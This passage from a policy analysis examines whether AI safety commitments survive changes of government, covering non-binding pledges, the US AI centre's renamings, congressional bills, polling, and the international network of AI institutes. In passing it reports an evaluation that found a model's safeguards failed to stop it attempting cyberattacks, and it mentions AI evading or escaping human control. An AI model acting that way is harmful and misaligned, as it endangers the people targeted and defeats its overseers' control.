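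Most states wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and other countries that have the technology were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). American and Russian opposition kept the UN arms conference from ordering negotiations on a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) complained that the military powers had imposed many obstacles.

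The countries whose weapons matter most would probably not join a binding agreement, at least at first. They might join a non-binding one, but any of their later governments could ignore it. This choice is more pressing because the drafting period ends in late 2028, around the next American presidential election, in which Trump cannot stand. The administration that negotiates the text may therefore leave the decision on signing to its successor.

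The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is legally binding, but it says that countries "should", not "shall", meet their emissions targets. This wording allowed the Obama administration to join without asking Congress. Rules on autonomous weapons could make a similar compromise, with compulsory reporting but only political promises to limit the weapons. A new government could still exceed the limits, but it would be legally required to report that it had done so.

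### Easy to sign, easy to drop

The obvious objection is that if a president can make a promise alone, the next president can drop it just as easily. Robert Lansing, the US Secretary of State, acknowledged this when he told senators that his 1917 agreement with Japan over China was a declaration of policy that would last "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue that policy".

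A government's choice of a non-binding agreement can be a warning that it may not follow through, so a partner offered only a pledge on AI might reasonably ask why. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said that her agency prefers non-binding agreements partly because it may lose the funding to carry them out. American officials tend to ask for binding agreements when they want to be sure the other side will comply. Hathaway adds in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that breaking a binding agreement can damage a country's reputation and bring reciprocal penalties even when no court is likely to enforce it.

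The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the usual example. The Obama administration made it non-binding and carried out its side by waiving sanctions under powers Congress had already given the president. To leave the deal in 2018, Trump mostly just had to stop issuing the waivers. The deal also undermines the claim that light agreements give a hostile successor little to attack. Although it had no legal force, at least in the American view, it was one of the most heavily attacked agreements of its time. Obscurity may protect a technical memorandum between AI institutes, but not a pledge that a president announces at a summit.

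Other light agreements have outlasted the governments that made them. The first Trump administration agreed with the Taliban in 2020 to withdraw American forces from Afghanistan by 1 May 2021. Biden extended the deadline to 31 August but carried out the withdrawal, saying that the Taliban would probably have attacked American troops if he had missed it. A century earlier, William Howard Taft, then Secretary of War, called an agreement on jurisdiction around the Panama Canal "revocable at will", but later administrations kept observing it.

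These cases do not show how often pledges survive, and neither do the databases of Bradley and colleagues, which count non-binding agreements when governments make them but do not track how long they last. The Afghan case does suggest that a successor will keep a pledge if dropping it would have serious enough consequences. Few AI pledges have that protection so far. A government that stopped following the Paris Call, for example, would lose little more than some goodwill.

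Supporters reply that the realistic alternative is often no agreement. When members of Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Bradley and colleagues agree that the United States probably could not have joined either the Iran deal or the Paris Agreement if the contested promises had been binding.

The reply works for incident channels and exchanges of test methods, where either side can stop cooperating if the other does. It is much weaker where one side must give up something valuable first, as a state does when it opens its laboratories to inspectors. Bradley and colleagues accept that a binding agreement may be preferable when one side must meet its obligations before the other.

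Partners can reduce this risk by dividing a large promise into small steps. In 1997 the United States pledged $10 million to help Russia modify reactors that produced plutonium. It raised the sum to $51 million the next year and to $80.8 million in 2000, so neither country had to make its full commitment in the first agreement. Inspections of AI laboratories could begin the same way, with each side making a single visit to one site.

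Countries can also write a pledge into domestic law or regulation. Congress passed an act to implement the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme to keep diamonds that finance wars out of world trade. The Basel Accords, a set of non-binding rules on banking, are the basis of binding regulations for banks. Like the act that implemented NAFTA, these domestic rules would stay in force even if a president lost interest in the underlying agreement.

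## The case for writing AI institutes into national law

When a country pledges to test AI models or share the results, somebody has to do the work. In most countries that is an AI institute, which a minister or president can usually set up, rename or close without the legislature's approval. If the institute were established in law, only the legislature could decide to close it.

How much a law protects an institute depends on the country's constitution. In the United States, repeal requires the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. A president who dislikes an institute may well lack those votes. In Britain or Canada, a new government with a majority can normally repeal such a law, though only after a public debate.

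A statute can also help an institute get funding. In Congress, an authorising law permits a programme and often names a sum, while a separate appropriation, usually passed each year, provides the money. An authorised sum gives the institute's supporters in Congress a figure to cite when they ask for a separate budget line, but legislators can still appropriate less than that, or nothing.

Writing an AI institute into national law gives foreign governments a stable partner. A memorandum between two institutes is more useful if both will still exist in five years, with the same duties, after the officials who signed it have left.

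### CAISI's history

The US Commerce Department announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Congress did not vote on it, which allowed a quick start. By the end of 2024, the institute had testing agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

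It also made the institute easy to change. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The non-profit SSTI reported that the centre would now be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

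The current mission statement, on the NIST page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes testing for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also requires the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A European institute that agreed to study risks with the old body now has a partner whose duties include opposing European rules.

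The centre expanded its testing, announcing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The commitment to test survived the change of president, but on the new government's terms.

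The centre's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the administration removed the centre's new head, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), while Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out too. NIST's director took over as acting head in July. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

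In June 2026 administration officials also told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. In July the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute still released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Joint technical work with a foreign partner evidently continued in the month the director left.

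By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the White House was planning to bring three of the centre's senior officials under two presidential advisers. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited those advisers to help manage the centre.

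Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The administration did not need a vote to make any of these changes.

### Three bills to authorise the centre

Members of Congress from both parties wrote three bills in 2026 that would put the centre into law. All three predate the latest name.

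The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), led by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, deals mainly with the centre. Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan also drafted the much larger *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would regulate the developers of the most advanced models and override many state AI laws. In the Senate, Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. The table compares the sections on the centre, using the June 2026 texts of the two House measures.

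| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | Young–Cantwell bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Measure AI risks, including those to national and economic security; help companies and agencies share information about them; keep the US ahead in AI research and evaluation | Keep the US ahead in AI; speed up secure adoption; measure and reduce national security risks | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
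| Location | NIST | Commerce Department, with no bureau named | NIST |
| Director | Commerce Secretary appoints a qualified person within three months of enactment | Commerce Secretary appoints within three months of the centre's creation | No provision for a separate head |
| Foreign institutes | May share information, collaborate and exchange staff | Must coordinate with counterparts, support joint testing with allies and coordinate US participation in international AI forums | Must coordinate with counterparts and support joint testing with allies |
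| Authorised money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment | None |

The most important difference for a foreign partner is that the first bill only permits the centre to cooperate with other countries' institutes, while the other two make cooperation one of its duties. Under the first bill, a director could end all such cooperation without breaking the law. That bill's permission also excludes institutes in countries that American law treats as adversaries, including China, so the centre could not rely on it to support the AI dialogue that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026.

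The sums are hard to compare directly because the $100 million would also pay for licensing private auditors and handling reports of safety incidents, neither of which the smaller bill requires. In committee, Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he too wanted a higher figure but did not want the argument over it to endanger the bill.

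Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press. The centre therefore already receives money without an authorising law, and a law authorising $20 million would not guarantee it more. Authorising a low figure might even harm the centre if those who write the annual budget treat that figure as the proper amount.

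The fees in the Great American AI Act draft would do more to protect the centre's income. The director could charge the licensed auditors and the largest AI developers for the centre's costs and spend the proceeds without waiting for a new appropriation, so the centre would keep some income if Congress cut its budget. But the draft does not require the director to charge fees, so an administration that wanted a smaller centre could decline to collect them. The fees would also make the centre partly dependent on money from companies whose models it evaluates.

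Both House measures contain sunset clauses, which limit their effect after a change of government. If Congress enacted them in early 2027, the draft's section on the centre would lapse in early 2030, about a year after the next president takes office. The smaller bill would last until early 2032, three years into that president's term. The Commerce Department could keep the centre going after either date, but with the same legal status it has today. Young and Cantwell's section has no expiry date, which makes it the most durable of the three on paper, though it provides no money for the centre.

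The Young–Cantwell bill also shows how a statute can follow an executive decision. A 2024 version would have written the AI Safety Institute into law under its original name, but Congress did not pass it. Young's office says in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) that the new version reflects the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the centre. The new government changed the body's purpose first and the bill's sponsors adapted to it, whereas supporters of statutory footing usually imagine the legislature settling that purpose before a hostile government arrives.

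### Where the bills stand

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest in Congress. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026 with five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics' bill page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, listed no later action. Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill in February 2026. Obernolte and Trahan released theirs in June as an unnumbered discussion draft.

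All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its two-year term ends in early January 2027. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, as Bullis notes in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). That month some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

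A small bill can still pass inside a larger one. The 2020 AI research law that both House measures would amend passed in that year's defence act. If none of the three bills passes this way, their sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats take over the majority. The technology coalition Chamber of Progress is already pressing that Congress for AI safety standards, as Dille reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026).

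The smaller of Obernolte's two measures has cross-party support and would require little. The larger would give the centre real regulatory work, which a later president would find harder to abandon, but it would also tie the centre's future to the dispute over state AI laws. A legislator who wants a permanent institute but also wants states to keep their own rules would have to choose.

### Institutes in other countries

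Few of the equivalent bodies abroad have a statute of their own, and governments have found several ways of doing without one.

Britain's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it in 2023 from an earlier taskforce, without an act of Parliament. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would legislate to make the institute an independent body, but a year later the government had not published a bill.

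The European Commission created its AI Office by an internal decision in January 2024 and could reorganise it the same way. But the AI Act, an EU law, makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models through the office. Neither the Commission nor any single member state can remove that responsibility alone, because the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments must agree to change the act.

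South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded research centre. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024. That agency has a secure legal position because a statute governs it, but the government created the institute itself by administrative decision. Canada launched its institute within its industry department in November 2024, with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years but no law establishing it.

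The British institute complicates the case for statutes because it seems to work well without one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* rates it as more effective than its American counterpart, although the two have agreed to share research and testing. OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in recent models, and the American centre with none. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

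The British institute seems to have gained more from a much larger budget and the support of the head of government than it would have from a statute. But its closeness to the prime minister could become a weakness, because a successor with other advisers and priorities could dismantle the institute without asking Parliament. Foreign governments cannot know in advance whether that will happen.

### What a statute does not prevent

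A law that creates an institute settles that it should exist. A government that wants something different from it can change almost everything else.

The mission is the easiest thing to change, because legislators tend to describe it broadly. All three American bills list many functions without ranking them. Under any of them, Lutnick could have carried out most of his 2025 reorganisation by moving staff from one listed function to another. The first bill even lets the director take any other action the director considers necessary to the centre's broad aims.

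The bills would also have done little to prevent the upheaval of 2026. Neither House bill gives the director a fixed term, requires Senate confirmation or limits the grounds for dismissal, so the administration could still have removed Burns after four days. Both set a deadline for appointing a director but no penalty for missing it. Under the first bill, the director "may" publish evaluations, so the June pause on public reports would have been lawful. The other two bills' sections on the centre do not require it to publish findings on particular models either.

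Establishing the centre in law might have slowed the White House's moves a little. Two of the bills would place it in NIST, so a president would need Congress to amend the act to transfer the whole body. But nothing in the bills clearly forbids lending three senior officials to presidential advisers.

Legislation protects an institute's name somewhat better than its work. In October 2026 the State Department ordered its staff to use "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles but to leave legal language alone, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). If other departments did the same, a centre that Congress had named would keep its legal name whatever appeared on its website. That would help a foreign institute tell whether its agreement was still with the same body, but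 not whether that body was still doing the same work.

The more serious gap concerns money and staff. A 1974 law restricts the president's power to withhold funds that Congress has appropriated, but disputes under it can outlast the budget year in which the government was supposed to spend the money. An administration can also leave posts empty, and losing a dozen good people could come close to abolishing a small technical centre. The first American bill provides special pay for up to 15 technical experts but does not require the government to hire any.

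Congress recognised the US Agency for International Development in a 1998 statute. But in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes, dismissed most of its staff and moved what remained into the State Department, without a law abolishing the agency. An AI institute would probably be easier to dismantle in this way, because it is much smaller and fewer people depend on it.

Stricter laws could require the centre to publish its evaluations within a set time, with secret details removed, or to notify Congress before it ends an agreement with a foreign institute. They could also give the director a fixed term that runs past the next election. As in a treaty, specific duties make it easier to see when a government has stopped complying, but they become outdated. An institute that has to run the tests legislators thought important in 2026 may have less time for the dangers of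 2029. Deadlines and reporting rules are therefore probably safer to fix in law than technical methods.

### How long agencies and programmes last

David Lewis (2002) found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that 62% of the American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. Political scientists had previously described government agencies as nearly immortal.

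The 62% figure can't be converted directly into an annual risk of termination. An agency created in 1950 had 47 years in which to end, while one created in 1995 had only two, so the share that eventually disappears must be higher than 62%. The count also includes agencies that presidents or department heads set up on their own authority, as the Commerce Department did with CAISI. The figure is good evidence that federal bodies can be terminated, but it doesn't predict the risk for an institute established by statute.

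In later work Lewis found that agencies lasted longer if their designers had insulated them from presidential control. Insulation can mean placing a body outside the main departments, giving its leaders fixed terms or requiring members from both parties. This may be partly because Congress insulates the agencies it cares about most and would have defended them anyway. Still, the finding raises doubts about how long the centre would last under the American bills, since all three would leave it inside the Commerce Department and none would give its director a protected term.

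In *After Enactment*, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied programmes rather than agencies, tracking when Congress ended or cut any federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end when the party make-up of Congress had shifted since they were created. Most federal programmes are based in law, so a statute evidently did not protect them from a change of majority.

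The two studies point to different threats. A statute mainly protects an institute from a new president acting alone, which is how CAISI got its new names and mission. It protects less well against a new Congress, which can repeal the law or stop funding the institute. A foreign government that relies on an American institute would therefore have to watch congressional elections every two years as well as presidential ones, and consider whether the party likely to win had voted for the institute.

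## The case for support from more than one party

Supporters of cross-party agreement argue that a commitment lasts when the parties that might later reverse it helped to write it, and that this matters more than whether it is a treaty, a statute or a memorandum. A government considering an AI agreement with another country should therefore find out what that country's opposition thinks of it before asking about its legal status.

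### Why shared support might last

Politicians who voted for an agreement find it awkward to attack it later, and they usually won something in the negotiations that they would lose by ending it. A new government also gains little from denouncing a policy that its own members backed. This effect weakens as those politicians retire, as happened with the climate convention.

Groups outside politics can help a policy last longer. *Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines why some American reforms last and others are undone. Airline deregulation in 1978 and tax reform in 1986 both passed with votes from both parties. Congress then spent years restoring tax breaks, because each break had a lobby and no lobby represented the many people who gained from a simpler tax code. Deregulation lasted because it abolished the board that had controlled fares, and airlines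 planned their routes and businesses around the new freedom, so going back would have cost them a great deal.

AI safety rules look more like the tax reform. They mainly benefit the public by preventing accidents, and nobody can identify the accidents that were prevented. But an agreement could create better-organised defenders, such as auditors licensed to check models, or developers that have paid for the required tests and do not want rivals to skip them.

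*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all called for strict limits on the same day. But companies are risky allies. *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026) argues that both parties in Congress have long tended to give in to the technology industry. A commitment that depends on companies to defend it may survive only in the form they prefer.

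### Votes, wording and public opinion

"Bipartisan" can mean that members of both parties voted for something, that the text uses language both can defend to their supporters, or that voters of both parties like the idea. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, the House committee approved the bill on CAISI unanimously, but few voters have heard of the centre. Mandatory safety rules have wide public support, but Congress has not passed them.

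Votes are the best evidence that a party owns a commitment, provided they come from people who will have influence later. The Young–Cantwell bill had two Republican and two Democratic sponsors in 2024 and cleared its committee, but the two Republicans did not have their party's support. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, the bill was kept out of the annual defence bill because a few Senate Republicans objected, including Ted Cruz, who now chairs the committee that cleared it.

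In parliamentary systems, a majority government can pass most things alone, so the opposition has a say only if the government invites it in. Danish governments and opposition parties often reach agreement through a written settlement called a *forlig*. Each party that signs can veto changes while the settlement lasts, and a party that wants to leave normally has to say so before an election, so that voters know. If such a settlement backed an AI agreement, foreign partners would also get some warning that a party planned to leave.

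### What voters of each party tell pollsters

American voters of both parties favour AI safety rules by large margins. The most detailed questions come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. One asked whether companies should have to build in safeguards, including ones to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, or whether there should be no regulation and users should bear all responsibility for illegal acts. Respondents chose safeguards by 78% to 8%, though the wording made that result likely. Support for federal oversight was lower, at 59%, when the question was about national-security testing.

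Other pollsters worded their questions differently. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll conducted by telephone and text message. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, which draws its respondents at random and so avoids some of the problems of volunteer panels. *Trump and AI* (2026) and a survey by Napolitan News Service (2026) were conducted online.

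| Poll | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| *Trump and AI*, September | 1,007 likely voters | Prioritise safety over innovation in AI | 80% | 73% |
| Balara, May | 1,002 registered voters | Regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
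| Labow, September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Napolitan News Service, March | 1,000 registered voters | Limited regulation is a bigger risk than strict rules that might let countries like China lead | 42% | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Support coordinating with allies on standards | 55% | 49% |
| Balara, May | 1,002 registered voters | The US should coordinate with other countries, not act independently | about 60% | about 40% |

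The last two rows matter most for international commitments. Voters agree across party lines that there should be rules, but they agree much less about making them with other countries. The six-point gap on working with allies could be chance, since the sample included only about 339 Republicans, but the gap in the Fox News poll is too wide to be chance. Coordination with allies was also the only one of the institute's 15 listed measures that fewer than half of Republicans supported. A president could therefore have solid public support for testing AI models at home but face a divided public over sharing the results abroad.

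These polls also do not show that voters would punish a government for reversing a commitment. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave the Democrats a much larger lead on AI, 42% to 29%, but it surveyed registered voters and recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. Opinions that shift this much with the answers offered are probably not yet very firm.

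### Choosing the words

Describing AI commitments as national-security measures is the approach most likely to attract Republican politicians, and it appeals somewhat more to Republican voters than to Democratic ones. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of Republicans supported national-security testing of the most capable models, compared with 56% of Democrats. But governments keep national-security work secret, even from allies, so a test result that two standards bodies would routinely share may be classified.

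Presidents of both parties have also justified AI policy by competition with China. Trump wants the United States to have the world's most powerful AI systems, while Biden stressed keeping the technology from adversaries (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats thought American leadership in AI was important. Competition with China can also be a reason to reject the rules it is supposed to support. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

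Wording about protecting children may be the easiest for parties to agree on. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) records that candidates of both parties campaigned on the issue in 2026, along with job losses and electricity bills. But concern for children leads mostly to rules on chatbots, which a country can make on its own. It gives a government little reason to let foreign inspectors into a laboratory or to warn another country that a model has escaped control.

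The Trump administration replaced "safety" with "standards" in CAISI's name, which made it easier for Republicans to sponsor a bill on the centre but also suggested that the centre should put less effort into the most serious dangers. Republican voters do not seem to have required the change, since 73% of them chose safety over innovation in September. The objection to the word came from officials and some legislators, so a later Republican administration might well drop that objection.

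### Washington after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. By WilmerHale's count, they won 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few undecided. They plan many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The outgoing Republican Congress, by contrast, mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could also bring closer ties to Europe.

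Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can still veto legislation. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to end debate on a bill and 12 to approve a treaty or override a veto. An override would also take about 34 House Republicans. So although Democrats control Congress, they cannot make a lasting international commitment on AI without Republican support.

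The present dispute is only partly between the parties. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described Trump's position in September as "all gas, no brakes". That month Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", which Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted with Xi Jinping's position. But in an AP-NORC poll, more than half of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. A Republican who succeeds Trump could support AI agreements without abandoning the party's voters.

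Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong AI bill early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Hashim thinks Trump might sign it, partly because companies have softened their opposition, but also that Democrats now have much less need to compromise. That could make the law less durable, because a bill that passes with five reluctant Republican votes has few Republican defenders. Trump's signature would, however, make it harder for the next Republican president to call the law a Democratic scheme.

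Politicians are also starting to claim the issue for their own party. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms. A companion essay is titled *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. The two titles are compatible with a common policy, and Trahan has written one with the Republican Jay Obernolte. But if AI rules become a Democratic achievement, Republicans will have more to gain by repealing them.

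### Whether agreement empties the content

A text supported by both parties can demand much more than a voluntary pledge, though critics say that a text acceptable to everyone will require little. Three Republicans and three Democrats together released the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements.

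As a concession, the bipartisan draft included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for being bipartisan but thought it did too little to justify the ban. Among voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats would bar states from regulating AI, although the question did not describe the draft's narrower ban. The compromise reflects what legislators and companies wanted, so it may have fewer defenders than its list of sponsors suggests.

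A weaker commitment can still be worth having if it lasts. Publishing risk assessments for ten years probably does more good than publishing better ones for two. But a partner that can inspect only the laboratories a company chooses to show learns very little, however long the arrangement lasts.

### Whether rivalry with China rules out agreement with China

A senator who voted for AI testing in order to beat China may feel cheated when a president offers to share the tests with Beijing. This effect is already visible in the House bill on CAISI, which bars cooperation with adversaries' institutes.

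Public opinion is less of an obstacle than it first appears. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over slowing down if that meant their country might fall behind. An agreement under which China also slowed down would largely remove the reason for the split, provided each side could check that the other was complying. Trump's understanding with Xi in Shenzhen also suggests that a president can talk about winning the AI race and still negotiate with China, although neither country's legislature voted on the understanding.

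"Human control" may be the best wording for this purpose. About eight in ten American adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for their government, with similar shares in both parties. China used almost the same phrase after Shenzhen, so supporters could defend the agreement in Washington without using an argument that offends China. The phrase is vague, though, and negotiators would still have to agree on what people must be able to do, such as shut a model down.

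### PEPFAR and the limits of goodwill

PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment and prevention abroad, is the hardest case for this approach. President George W. Bush, a Republican, proposed it in 2003, and Congress renewed it several times with votes from both parties, including an 80 to 16 Senate vote in 2008. The US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. Churches, charities and partner governments defended it, so it had organised support as well as shared ownership.

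In January 2025 President Trump froze foreign aid, and orders to stop work soon interrupted HIV services in many countries. The administration issued a waiver for life-saving treatment within days, but some clinics stayed closed because their money did not arrive. The administration also cancelled many contracts and dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had carried out much of the programme's work, and none of these steps required a vote in Congress.

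Support had already weakened by then. In 2023 some Republicans blocked the usual five-year renewal, claiming that the money indirectly supported abortion, and Congress later agreed only to an extension until March 2025. But enough support remained to stop one cut in 2025. When the administration asked Congress to cancel $400 million of the programme's funds, Republican senators objected and the Senate removed that cut from a much larger package.

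Cross-party support therefore protected PEPFAR where the administration needed votes, but much less where the administration could act alone. Most of the people who depended on PEPFAR lived abroad and could not vote in American elections, an unusual political weakness that an AI agreement could share. If an agreement also sent American hospitals and banks early warnings of AI-enabled attacks, some of the first people to notice its absence would be voters.

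## The case for multilateral bodies and industry practice

A commitment is vulnerable when one government can stop all the work behind it. A possible remedy is to give some of that work to people outside the government. International bodies employ staff who answer to many countries. AI companies run their own safety tests and may keep running them because a foreign regulator, an American state or a large customer expects it.

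### How an international body outlasts a member's interest

Most international organisations have a secretariat of permanent staff who work for the organisation as a whole. A new government can replace its own delegates, but it can't dismiss the people who prepare the meetings and write the reports. Members usually approve a budget in advance and divide the cost by a formula, so a government that stops paying builds up a debt that the others can see. Regular reporting has a similar effect, because the other members can see when a government hasn't submitted its report.

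A secretariat can also look for other funding. In 2018 the United States announced that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The agency lobbied other governments to contribute more, and it stayed open (Debre and Dijkstra 2020, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*).

A member that stays in a body to obstruct it is harder to handle than one that gradually withdraws. For example, the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*). Obstruction is easiest in bodies that decide by consensus, because a single government can hold up new work.

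### The network of AI institutes

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, about two weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement (2024), the network planned to research the risks of advanced AI, develop common ways of testing models, agree on how to interpret the results, and help countries at every level of development take part. Each of the four plans included the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member made a very specific commitment.

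The United States was the network's first chair. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped the word from their own institutes' names, and the new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

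The network's members stayed and continued their work. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how independent evaluators should choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and decide what records to keep. Smaller members also contributed papers. Canada's institute, for instance, argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards. The network plans to turn next to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

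The network has kept all ten members through a change of American president and delivered one of its founding promises, common testing practices, after 20 months. But its focus has narrowed. The 2024 statement included the aim of finding ways to reduce risks as well as understand them, while the new name and the Seoul guidance are about measurement. Agreement between institutes on how to measure a danger does not oblige their governments to act on it.

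The network also lacks most of the protections that a secretariat provides. No treaty created it, and it relies on its members' institutes for staff. Its coordinator is an institute that British ministers could reorganise without a vote. Separate bilateral agreements could continue if the network dissolved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists British agreements with the United States, Singapore and Canada.

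### The OECD's reporting scheme

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, uses its large permanent staff to collect safety reports from AI companies. The scheme grew out of a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 group of leading economies agreed in October 2023. Companies answer standard questions about how they identify risks, protect their models, respond to incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

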